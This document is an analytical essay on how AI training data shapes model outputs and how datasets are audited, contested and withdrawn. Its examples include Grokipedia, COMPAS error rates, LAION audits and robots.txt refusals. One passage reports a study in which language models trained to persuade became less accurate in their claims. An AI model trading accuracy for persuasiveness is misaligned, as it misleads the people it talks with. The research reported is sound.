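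*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments that came closer to testing the whole chain from data to belief. Researchers trained a model on people's slightly biased judgments of whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and the model exaggerated the bias. Other participants then gave their own judgments and saw the model's. They changed their answer in 33% of cases where the model disagreed with them, and their later judgments became more biased. Critics of training data worry about this sequence, but judging faces on a screen is very different from forming beliefs about society.

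### Indian writers and American suggestions

Writing tools may change how people express themselves even if their opinions stay the same. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking a boss for leave. Some of them got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

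AI suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44), on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The writing of Indians who used the AI moved further toward that of Americans who wrote alone (d = 0.22) than the writing of Americans who used it moved toward that of Indians (d = 0.12). Software correctly identified each writer's country 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 60% for the emails, where writers had no reason to mention local food or festivals.

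The essays also lost detail. Indians writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those given AI suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, sweets and gifts. The change in whom they wrote about was less clear. Of the Indians writing without AI, 13 of 24 chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 writing with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

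The statistical tests overstate the strength of the evidence because Agarwal and colleagues compared the two countries by treating 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote them. Indians also used more of the suggested text, about 53% of each essay compared with 42% for Americans, which may account for some of the difference in how much the tool changed each group's writing. Nobody checked whether participants later wrote differently without the tool or thought differently about Diwali. Naaman also worked on both studies of opinionated assistants, so experiments by unconnected groups would be particularly useful.

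### Musk's plan to rewrite the record

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, his AI company's chatbot, would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", as Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*. Developers would then retrain Grok on the new version. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much "garbage". One company would decide what counts as an error in the record, which goes well beyond filtering.

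The most visible result so far is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by 2026, according to Lawfare (2026). Musk said that Grok went through the top million Wikipedia articles to add, change and delete material. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many entries copied Wikipedia almost entirely and that the entries that differed were often poorly sourced. *What did Elon change?* (2025) also found heavy borrowing, as well as more citations to questionable websites and some citations to conversations with Grok.

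When researchers had four language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians, all four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. The researchers found that Grokipedia favored politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favored socially liberal ones.

By February 2026, Grok was suggesting and approving most edits to Grokipedia, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April and had started accepting them again by October, when IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported on a redesign. If Grok's developers train it on these articles, it will learn partly from its own earlier output, but none of these reports establishes that they have done so. Grokipedia can also influence other companies' models without retraining. In a Guardian test that Muntinga (2026) summarizes in *Guardian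 research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia several times.

Musk's company could also change Grok's answers much faster by editing its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed Grok's answers had moved to the right after the company changed the prompt in July 2025. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates, according to the news site The Decoder. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025).

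The test supports the institutional view, because the owner changed what the chatbot said without changing its training data. It also shows that the owner's control was clumsy, since the leftward shifts were presumably not what Musk wanted. What Grok had learned in training may have limited how far new instructions could shift its answers.

### Rules in China and the United States

China regulates training data directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and use lawful sources of data. Under February 2024 guidance from a national standards committee, developers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and political material that threatens state power counts as such. They must also check at least 4,000 training records by hand and find at least 98% acceptable.

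Chinese models favor their government, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the rules on data. In Messing's comparison of nine current models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most pro-China answers in both Chinese and English, while most other models leaned that way mainly in Chinese. The web text that all developers can collect therefore probably does not fully explain the difference. China also requires companies to test finished models and make them refuse certain questions, so developers could get the same answers through later tuning.

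President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", regulates purchases instead. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet the order's standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order doesn't list what training data may contain. A supplier can meet part of the order's requirements by disclosing the model's system prompt or test results.

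*Changing Tunes* followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using 200 political questions. The models' answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted somewhat to the right. The study doesn't establish that the order caused the drift, and companies change their models for many other reasons.

### Later tuning and more accurate beliefs

Developers can sometimes override what a model learned in pre-training. In 2024 David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of center. Five models that had only been pre-trained scored near the center, which suggests that later tuning produced the lean. But those five often gave incoherent answers, so their scores may mean little. Researchers blame both pre-training and later tuning, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

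The American company Perplexity provided a clearer example in February 2025. It further trained DeepSeek's R1 model, which avoided subjects that China censors, on about 40,000 prompts so that it would discuss them. Perplexity didn't have to repeat the pre-training. Tuning doesn't always have this effect. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the influence of the scripted news survived ordinary post-training in English. The difference may be that Perplexity aimed its tuning at the behavior it wanted to change.

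AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. No one tracked the effects of biased pictures or writing suggestions for nearly that long. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated nearly all of them true. The model needed detailed information about each theory to answer its believers, and most of that information came from training data.

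In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and more than a third of the effect on people's opinions remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

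## What numbers about a dataset can and cannot show

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains about 20,000 messages posted to 20 online discussion lists in the 1990s. Researchers use it to test whether software can sort texts by subject, with the name of the list as the label. For *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), Cech, Wegen and colleagues read 100 messages labeled "alt.atheism" and found that only 26 were about atheism. One of the others was about the causes of depression. A model can score well by learning which list a message came from, and nobody could tell from the score that it had learned little about atheism.

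Cech and colleagues also reviewed 15 papers that used the dataset and found that none discussed in detail whether it suited the purpose. They conclude that assessing a dataset only by counts, rates and other numbers is "unsuitable". People also have to read the records and find out where the labels came from.

They checked only one label out of 20, using the first 100 messages in file order rather than a random sample. When they did the same with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all 100 images labeled zero were zeros. "26 out of 100" is also a statistic. They had to read each message to judge it, and then count to learn how common the problem was. So the dispute is about which faults no number can reveal and which go unnoticed only because someone chose the wrong number.

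### Small effects that compound

In *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, Narayanan (2022), himself a quantitative researcher, argues in detail against relying on numbers. The lecture is about discrimination, but much of it applies to any dataset about people.

About 1% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies were Black at the time, compared with about 7% of the companies' employees. Narayanan shows how a tiny bias could produce such a gap. Suppose an employee becomes chief executive after 20 years of good quarterly reviews, and managers score white employees 2.5% higher than equally good Black ones. After 80 reviews, the advantage is

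1.025^80 ≈ 7.2,

or about sevenfold.

A 2.5% difference is hard to detect in the reviews themselves. If scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and 7% of the reviews are of Black employees, a researcher needs about 17,000 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard test. Narayanan's rough estimate is tens of thousands.

The sevenfold figure assumes that each advantage multiplies the earlier ones. If they only added up, 80 of them would make a threefold difference. The calculation shows a possible cause of the gap but doesn't prove that it is the actual one. A company with 50,000 employees writes 200,000 quarterly reviews a year, which is enough to find the bias if it looked.

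The argument is a good reason not to judge an institution by one round of decisions, but it doesn't justify distrusting numbers that cover whole careers or longer. Narayanan praises such work, including a study that found that families who were rich in Florence 600 years ago are still richer than others today.

### Snapshots taken by the organization under suspicion

Narayanan calls most datasets snapshots, because they come from one system at one time. Each year, inspectors in the invented welfare office check 750 of the 5,000 households in district A. If they visit the same 750 every year, the other 4,250 never see an inspector. If they pick 750 at random each year, about 80% of households get at least one visit within ten years (1 − 0.85^10). A table that covers one year could look the same in both cases.

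The organization that people suspect of discriminating often also produces the data. When technology companies faced criticism for employing few Black, minority and women engineers, they published figures for their whole workforces, which did not show who held the best-paid jobs.

Narayanan also uses the study of Uber drivers' pay as an example. Women were 2.7 times as likely as men to stop driving for Uber, but the 71-page paper mentions this only in passing, and its authors had no ready-made data on harassment complaints. Narayanan assumes that harassment was part of the reason women stopped, but the lecture has no data on it either.

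Uber asked Narayanan to test whether someone could identify riders from its trip records, but the project fell through. Narayanan now believes the company wanted a report on privacy risks to help it stall regulators who were asking for the records. Even an entirely accurate report could have served that purpose.

Better data would solve much of this. Researchers can follow people for years, as one American study has done with thousands of disadvantaged families. Outsiders can also collect their own records, as the activists who count feminicides do. Both take a lot of work, and Narayanan admits that he, like most senior researchers, advises students to choose questions that existing datasets can answer.

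### Who has to prove what

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption the researcher keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough. In studies of discrimination, the null hypothesis is almost always that there is no discrimination.

The choice of who has to prove their claim can decide the result. Random checks in the invented welfare office found 10% fraud in both districts, with a margin of error of about four percentage points for the difference. The true rates could therefore differ by three points in either direction. Whether the residents of district A have to prove that they are no more dishonest than people in B, or the office has to prove that they are, the side with the burden of proof fails.

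In Narayanan's example from the pandemic, some scientists said there was no evidence that vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Others replied that there was no evidence that the vaccines worked less well. Both statements were true, but they encouraged opposite decisions. Narayanan thinks researchers could equally well presume that a gap like the one among chief executives is due to discrimination, and ask doubters to disprove it.

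That would sometimes blame an employer for a gap with an innocent cause. American courts use a compromise that Narayanan considers worth studying. The worker first presents evidence, such as a disparity, and the employer must then give a business reason for it. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have met the same need.

Researchers can also miss discrimination by holding too much constant. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the paired applications differed only in whether the name was typically white or typically Black, so the experiment couldn't detect employers who reject people from the "wrong part of town". In a study of car dealers, Black and white testers wore the same outfits, so the researchers couldn't measure any penalty for how Black customers dress. Both studies measure a narrow effect well, but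 it is a mistake to treat that effect as the total amount of discrimination.

But someone who reads records instead of counting them also needs a starting assumption. An investigator reading 100 rejected applications has to decide how suspicious the rejections must look before the employer owes an explanation.

### Measures that depend on another model

The measures researchers use to compare datasets, such as distance and density, often rely on a model trained on other data. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model assigns the words in the text a geometric mean probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity is 40.

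A model trained mostly on newspapers might assign a perplexity of 40 to a news report and 200 to an equally fluent message in a dialect. A developer who discards everything above 100 as garbled would then discard the dialect message. If the model had been trained on the dialect instead, the same cutoff might remove the news report.

In the paper that proposed measuring datasets, Mitchell and colleagues concede that some common measures of image quality use a model trained on ImageNet, so faults in ImageNet's categories can affect the results. If everyone used the same model, the results would be comparable but would all share its biases.

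This objection doesn't apply to every number. Anyone can count duplicate records or measure sentence length without a model. When a measure needs a model, people can label a sample by hand and check how often the model is right.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. As Narayanan recounts, the software had wrongly rated as high risk about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white ones. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

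Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" (2017). The explanation uses four rates:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people in a group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

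In a hypothetical example, two groups, each of 1,000 people, have base rates of 50% and 30%. A tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both groups, so it seems to treat them alike.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged (60% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
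| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating in group 1. The same steps work for any numbers. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's formula:

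false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool produces no false positives or catches nobody. More training data wouldn't change this.

The court can choose which rate to leave unequal. To bring group 1's false positive rate down to 17% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, while still missing only 40% of group 2's. If the tool instead kept the miss rate at 40%, its precision in group 1 would have to rise to 78%, so a high-risk rating would mean a 78% chance of reoffending for a defendant in group 1 and a 60% chance for one in group 2. Defendants who won't reoffend have most to gain from equal false positive rates, while a judge may want a rating to mean the same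 thing for everyone, and no calculation can show whose concern should come first.

The base rates may be wrong, because they usually come from arrests. If half the people in each group reoffended, but police arrested all the reoffenders in group 1 and only three in five in group 2, the recorded rates would be 50% and 30%. Researchers might detect this error with other data, such as surveys of victims. They would still have to choose between the fairness rules wherever the groups' true rates differed.

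This is the strongest argument that numbers are insufficient, because it holds even if every record is accurate. But people needed mathematics to discover that these reasonable demands are incompatible, and to work out what they would have to give up to meet one of them. Nobody could have learned either from reading defendants' files.

Narayanan also argues that regulators come to define a problem by the numbers they can easily check. One hiring tool scored applicants from a 30-second video, to two decimal places, and a bookshelf in the background could change the scores substantially. According to Narayanan, regulators mainly ask whether such tools select fewer Black applicants than white ones. A tool that picked people at random would pass this test, although it would be useless and unfair to qualified applicants. The problem here is that regulators ask for too few numbers. Testing whether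 the scores predicted job performance would quickly show that the tool doesn't work.

### Looking at 100 lines

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, show how much people can learn by looking at a dataset's records. They examined text in many languages from five public collections used to train translation software and language models. Companies and researchers had mostly judged these collections by how well models trained on them performed, usually in widely used languages.

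Fifty-one volunteers checked up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language samples. They marked whether each line was real text in the right language and whether any accompanying translation was correct. Fifteen samples had no usable lines, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87 samples. Much of the "Hawaiian" text in one collection was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, the "Zambian sign language" text consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves.

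Some errors would be hard to find by checking only the form of a sentence. In one translation pair, the English line named Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister and the Dutch line named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation model trained on such pairs may learn to swap facts.

An overall average would have hidden most of these problems:

| Collection | Usable lines, every language counted equally | Usable lines, languages weighted by size |
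|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |

English makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR, so the weighted average depends heavily on English. Someone building a model for a small language would learn more from the figure for that language alone. The audit therefore supports both reading the data and choosing averages more carefully.

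Automatic checks were a poor substitute. A standard language detector averaged only 40.6% precision on CCAligned. A more advanced detector raised the typical share of usable text in the worst samples from 13.8% to 43.9%, but also threw away 77.5% of the good sentences.

On CCAligned, volunteers who didn't speak a language agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable, but only 66% of the time when choosing among six categories. Checking 100 lines took from under two minutes for good English to two hours for an unfamiliar language. The team deliberately chose many of the smallest languages, so the results don't describe the collections as a whole.

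### Searching a collection

Sampling is a poor way to find out what a collection contains about one subject. For this purpose, Piktus and colleagues built a search engine for ROOTS, the text that BigScience volunteers collected to train their language model, BLOOM.

Earlier research had found that GPT-3 often continued the phrase "Two Muslims walked into" with violence. Piktus and colleagues sampled ten of BLOOM's continuations, and four mentioned guns or death. They then searched ROOTS, BLOOM's training data, for "Two Muslims". Many passages from the OSCAR part of ROOTS mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. A developer who wanted to reduce the association could start with the OSCAR passages.

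This is useful evidence about where to look, but weak evidence about how common the problem is. The paper gives no count of the violent passages. Ten continuations are also too few to conclude that BLOOM was less biased than GPT-3, for which researchers had reported a rate of 66%. With four out of ten, BLOOM's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Another search shows why someone has to read the passages a computer counts. The phrase "death of Queen Elizabeth" appears 231 times in ROOTS, in passages about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. The count alone might suggest that BLOOM's training data included text about the death of Elizabeth II in 2022.

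Akiki and colleagues created Spacerini so that people could build such search engines for other collections with little programming. They present it as a complement to the measures that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. They argue that researchers who can't easily inspect a large dataset are more likely to release models trained on data they don't truly understand. They also want journalists, linguists and students to be able to inspect datasets themselves. Akiki and colleagues demonstrate 13 search engines but don't test whether users find faults that measurements miss. The free version was also limited to 50 gigabytes, far too little for the 1.6 terabytes of ROOTS.

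*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of earlier research, reports that people found some of the most disturbing material in datasets by looking through them manually. It recommends combining manual inspection with quantitative analysis, but notes that the largest datasets are too big for anyone to examine thoroughly.

### LAION's images

LAION, a nonprofit, has assembled some of the largest public collections for training image models. They consist of links to pictures on the web, each paired with the description a website gave it. LAION-400M, released in 2021, had about 414 million pairs and came with a search page. Users soon noticed that harmless searches returned pornography.

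In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) entered words such as "Asian" and "Aunty" on the search page and got images clearly taken from pornographic websites, including scenes of rape. The search software might have been responsible for choosing these images, so they also searched the descriptions directly. Of 34,516 entries containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 34.1% had a sexual or related term in the description or web address.

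LAION had said that less than 1% of the collection was unsuitable for viewing at work. Both figures could be true, because the 11,782 "Desi" entries with such terms make up only about 0.003% of the collection and hardly affect the overall percentage. That percentage is of little use to someone who wants pictures of South Asian women.

LAION had also used a model to flag unsuitable images. The model flagged only 164 of those 11,782 entries and rated 9,327 as unlikely to be unsuitable. But Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that their filter was crude. It looked for seven terms, including "hot", and if it also matched parts of words, it would have counted any web address containing "photo". Both the 34.1% and the model's apparent failure rate could therefore be too high. A reader could estimate the error by opening a random sample of the matches.

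Researchers cannot check some material by looking at it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the larger LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of this dataset. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used software that computes a kind of fingerprint for each picture and compares it with databases kept by child-protection organizations, and they did not view the abuse images.

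The search found many hundreds of known abuse images. Fingerprints can only identify known pictures, so Thiel also used other software to find similar ones, and outside organizations verified the new candidates. The matching depended on human judgment, because someone had to identify the original images before their fingerprints could go into a database.

Fortune (2023) reported that LAION took its datasets down. LAION republished the collection in August 2024 without 2,236 suspect links. The original had some 5.8 billion images, so a random sample of a million would probably have contained none of the suspect ones. Reading random samples is therefore a poor way to find very rare but serious faults. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* makes a related case about personal information, which its 2025 audit found in a collection of 12.8 billion image-text samples. Anyone whose private details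 appear in the collection has grounds for complaint, however small the percentage.

### Tracing a model's words

Newer tools start from a model's output and search for matching training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo language models, whose developers publish all the training data. The training data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

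The tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones, about 23 for a typical answer. Then it retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds.

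When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in several documents. A user can open those documents and judge whether the sources are reliable.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from other pages with different wording, and a common phrase can match documents that had no influence on the answer. To show that documents caused an answer, a researcher has to train models with and without them, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state news.

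Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones, which many unrelated programs also contain.

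### The limits of reading

Reading a dataset also has faults. People who search for "Two Muslims" already suspect what they will find, violent passages are easier to remember than dull ones, and readers disagree with one another. Nobody can read all of a dataset as large as ROOTS, which has almost 600 million documents. At one minute each, a single reader would need more than 1,100 years without a break.

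Some patterns can be found only by counting. Cech and colleagues counted addresses and found that 3% of the people in 20 Newsgroups had written 27% of the messages, which a person who read 100 messages would hardly have noticed. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of two LAION collections, cites an estimate that nearly 30% of the entries in the larger one, about 700 million, are duplicates. The audit also found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection than in LAION-400M, a difference too small to establish by browsing.

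Software can now do some of the reading. Liu and colleagues had a person rate the relevance of retrieved documents, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o do the same, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides labels for the people in the entire collection. Earlier audits had mostly covered only part of the collection or only its text. Using software largely overcomes the problem of scale, but it brings back the problem with perplexity, because every label now depends on another model's output.

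### Which limits better numbers could remove

Narayanan wants numbers to have a smaller role, but says that almost none of the limits the lecture describes are inherent to quantitative work. That seems right for compounding effects, snapshots and faulty measuring models. Researchers can deal with these by collecting longer records, getting data from outside the organization and checking models against human labels. Narayanan also makes a stronger claim, that quantitative methods currently do more harm than good in the study of discrimination. The lecture supports this with well-chosen examples, but these can't show how typical they are.

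Even perfect data would leave two limits. First, before anyone can count messages about atheism, someone has to define what that category includes. Software can apply the definition to a million messages, but it has to get the definition from someone's labels or instructions. Second, people must choose between competing values, as in the COMPAS dispute. Deciding where the burden of proof lies is partly such a choice, because a researcher can report every gap that fits the data, but someone still has to decide what to do while the answer is uncertain.

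Cech and colleagues' call for reading follows from the problem of definitions, not from the conflict between values, which reading can't resolve either. A judge who had read every file in Broward County would still have to decide which error rates should be equal. Reading might help the judge understand what a wrongful detention does to a person, but another judge could read the same files and choose differently.

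### A combined design

Cech and colleagues propose that people read a dataset's records before measuring them. Readers form a hypothesis, for example that a label is too vague, and then plot the whole dataset so that similar items appear close together. In the researchers' plot of 20 Newsgroups, the "atheism" messages were scattered widely, as they expected from their reading. The zeros in MNIST mostly formed a tight cluster, but one odd-looking zero sat among the sevens. When the researchers looked at the image, they could still recognize it as a zero. Such plots distort distances, so a cluster doesn't prove that its items form a meaningful category.

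In the invented welfare office's table, 9,900 households are labeled "no fraud". An analyst who checks only the totals sees a fraud rate of 1% and no missing labels. If the analyst pulls 100 of the "no fraud" files at random, about 91 will have no inspector's report. A search of the full table then shows that 9,000 households were never checked. Neither the files nor the totals contain the actual fraud rate, but the office can estimate it by inspecting households at random.

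An auditor can combine three methods to examine a huge collection of web text. Random samples from each language or group show what ordinary records look like. At least two people should label each sampled record without knowing what the other chose. Targeted searches find rare and serious faults, which the auditor should report as examples, not as a rate. Software can estimate how common a fault is in the whole collection, once the auditor has compared its labels with the human ones.

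The comparison also allows a correction. If the software catches a known share of bad records and wrongly flags a known share of good ones, then

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose software flags 5% of all pages in a dataset as hateful. In a hand-labeled sample, it catches 80% of hateful pages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The true share of hateful pages is then about (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8%. The software might also flag 5% of pages in a particular dialect. If it still catches 80% of hateful pages there but wrongly flags 4.5% of harmless ones, the true share is only about 0.7%. A developer who skipped this correction would think hateful pages were as common in the dialect as in the whole dataset, and might delete many harmless dialect pages.

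The auditor should publish the average, the results for each group, and the definitions the readers used. If people disagree about a definition or about which errors matter most, the auditor can show how the numbers change under each choice, though this doesn't settle who gets to choose. Nearly all of this requires access to the records, which the developers of most advanced models don't give to outsiders.

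## Who can contest a dataset, and whether it changes anything

From 2015, an Amsterdam program called the Top400 selected children and young adults whose behavior worried the police and the city, then intervened in their lives for at least two years. A model called Prokid picked 125 of them, who had been in contact with the police but had never been arrested or charged. The city advised its staff not to mention Prokid or the word "algorithm" when parents asked why their child was on the list, according to Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues in *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*.

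Parents can't dispute a dataset if they don't know it was involved. People who do know have several ways to object, but most were designed for engineers, website owners or lawyers.

### Documentation

In "Datasheets for Datasets", first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard set of questions, much as electronic parts come with a sheet stating their operating limits. The questions cover why the makers built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it. They also cover whether the people in the data consented and can later withdraw consent.

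A datasheet for the invented welfare office would have to state that inspectors checked only 1,000 of 10,000 households and that an analyst labeled the rest "no fraud". Any reader could then see the fault without opening the table.

There is some evidence that datasheets help engineers. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd watched 23 engineers work on a problem that involved troubling training data. Those who had a datasheet were more likely to bring up ethical issues without being prompted. The study didn't test whether they would have built a different product.

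Many datasheets are incomplete. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analyzed 7,433 dataset cards, a shorter form of datasheet, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or makers of popular datasets may have more reason to write it. The section on what to consider before using the data, which covers bias and social effects, had the least text, though data subjects would need it most.

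### Refusal

A website's owner can use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away. One line names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the next lists the parts of the site it shouldn't enter. A crawler can ignore the file and collect the pages anyway.

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for this and other signs of refusal in English-language samples of CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs in which an earlier audit had found personal information. The 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures accounted for about 45% of a sample, and 60% of their pictures came from sites whose terms of use prohibit scraping, the automatic copying of content in bulk.

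They also estimated that about 122 million of the collection's English entries carry a copyright notice or claim. A copyright notice claims ownership but doesn't mention AI training, so this estimate overstates the number of clear refusals. Most of the claims were in data inside the picture files that a person looking at the picture wouldn't see.

Software has trouble finding watermarks that people can see. Lee and colleagues examined 955 random pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. In a standard test, 97% of the pictures that one detector flagged had watermarks. In CommonPool, only 43% did, and the detector missed about half of the watermarks. Watermarks are rarer in CommonPool, but that alone would have lowered the 97% only to about 83%. The detector also mistook ordinary text in pictures for watermarks. A developer who used it to filter the full collection would therefore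 remove many pictures without watermarks and keep hundreds of millions with them.

Some refusals get lost because of how the dataset is built. CommonPool records the address of each picture file but not the page where it appeared, and large sites often keep their pictures on separate servers. If a photographer writes "not for AI training" on the page, nobody who downloads the dataset will see it.

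When a dataset contains links instead of pictures, someone can keep a picture out of later downloads by deleting it from the web, but this doesn't remove it from existing copies or models. In the smallest version of CommonPool, only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million links still led to a picture.

The right to refuse the use of a picture in a dataset often belongs to the website rather than the person who made the picture or appears in it. Reddit, similarly, decided to sell its users' posts to Google. Enze Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that many wanted to block AI crawlers but had never heard of robots.txt or couldn't edit it because a hosting company controlled the file.

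Many website owners have used their power to refuse collection. The Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 web domains in 2024 and found that within a year, owners had used robots.txt files to put off limits 28% of the text from the most important sources in C4, Google's web text collection. These refusals have clearly changed what developers who respect them can collect, but their effect on less scrupulous developers is harder to measure.

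Individuals mostly refuse or consent by clicking a button. In experiments that Crooks and colleagues describe, people signed up for an invented social network whose terms contained absurd clauses. Of 543 students, 93% agreed to hand over their first-born child, and 83% of 500 older adults agreed to give up a kidney or other organ. Most hadn't opened the privacy policy. If a company treats such clicks as permission to train a model, its record of consent is not evidence that anybody made a choice.

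A more determined group did little better. Forty-seven people kept diaries in 2020 while they tried to find out what information social media platforms had about them. They ran into hidden settings, unfamiliar file formats and misleading answers. One wrote, "What could I have done: Refused?"

### Withdrawal

Researchers at MIT and New York University built the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's categories. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the dataset's labels included racist and sexist slurs. The creators took it offline that summer and asked everyone to delete their copies. They said they couldn't check the pictures by eye, because each was only 32 pixels wide.

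Researchers still widely use two test sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures come from the same collection. Their makers relabeled the pictures with words like "airplane" and "frog", so the slurs didn't carry over. But CIFAR-100 also has 3,000 pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, who had no say in being included in the original collection or in CIFAR-100.

Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of some 100,000 people. The artist Adam Harvey found that the "celebrities" included journalists and critics of surveillance. Microsoft removed the dataset in 2019, after the Financial Times reported on it, and explained only that the employee who ran the site had left the company.

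Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan then examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. They found that researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a withdrawn dataset of surveillance video, hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals. Other people had posted copies, cleaned-up versions under new names and models trained on the originals. Microsoft's vague explanation probably contributed to the continued use, since a researcher who came across a copy had no clear notice that anything was wrong with it.

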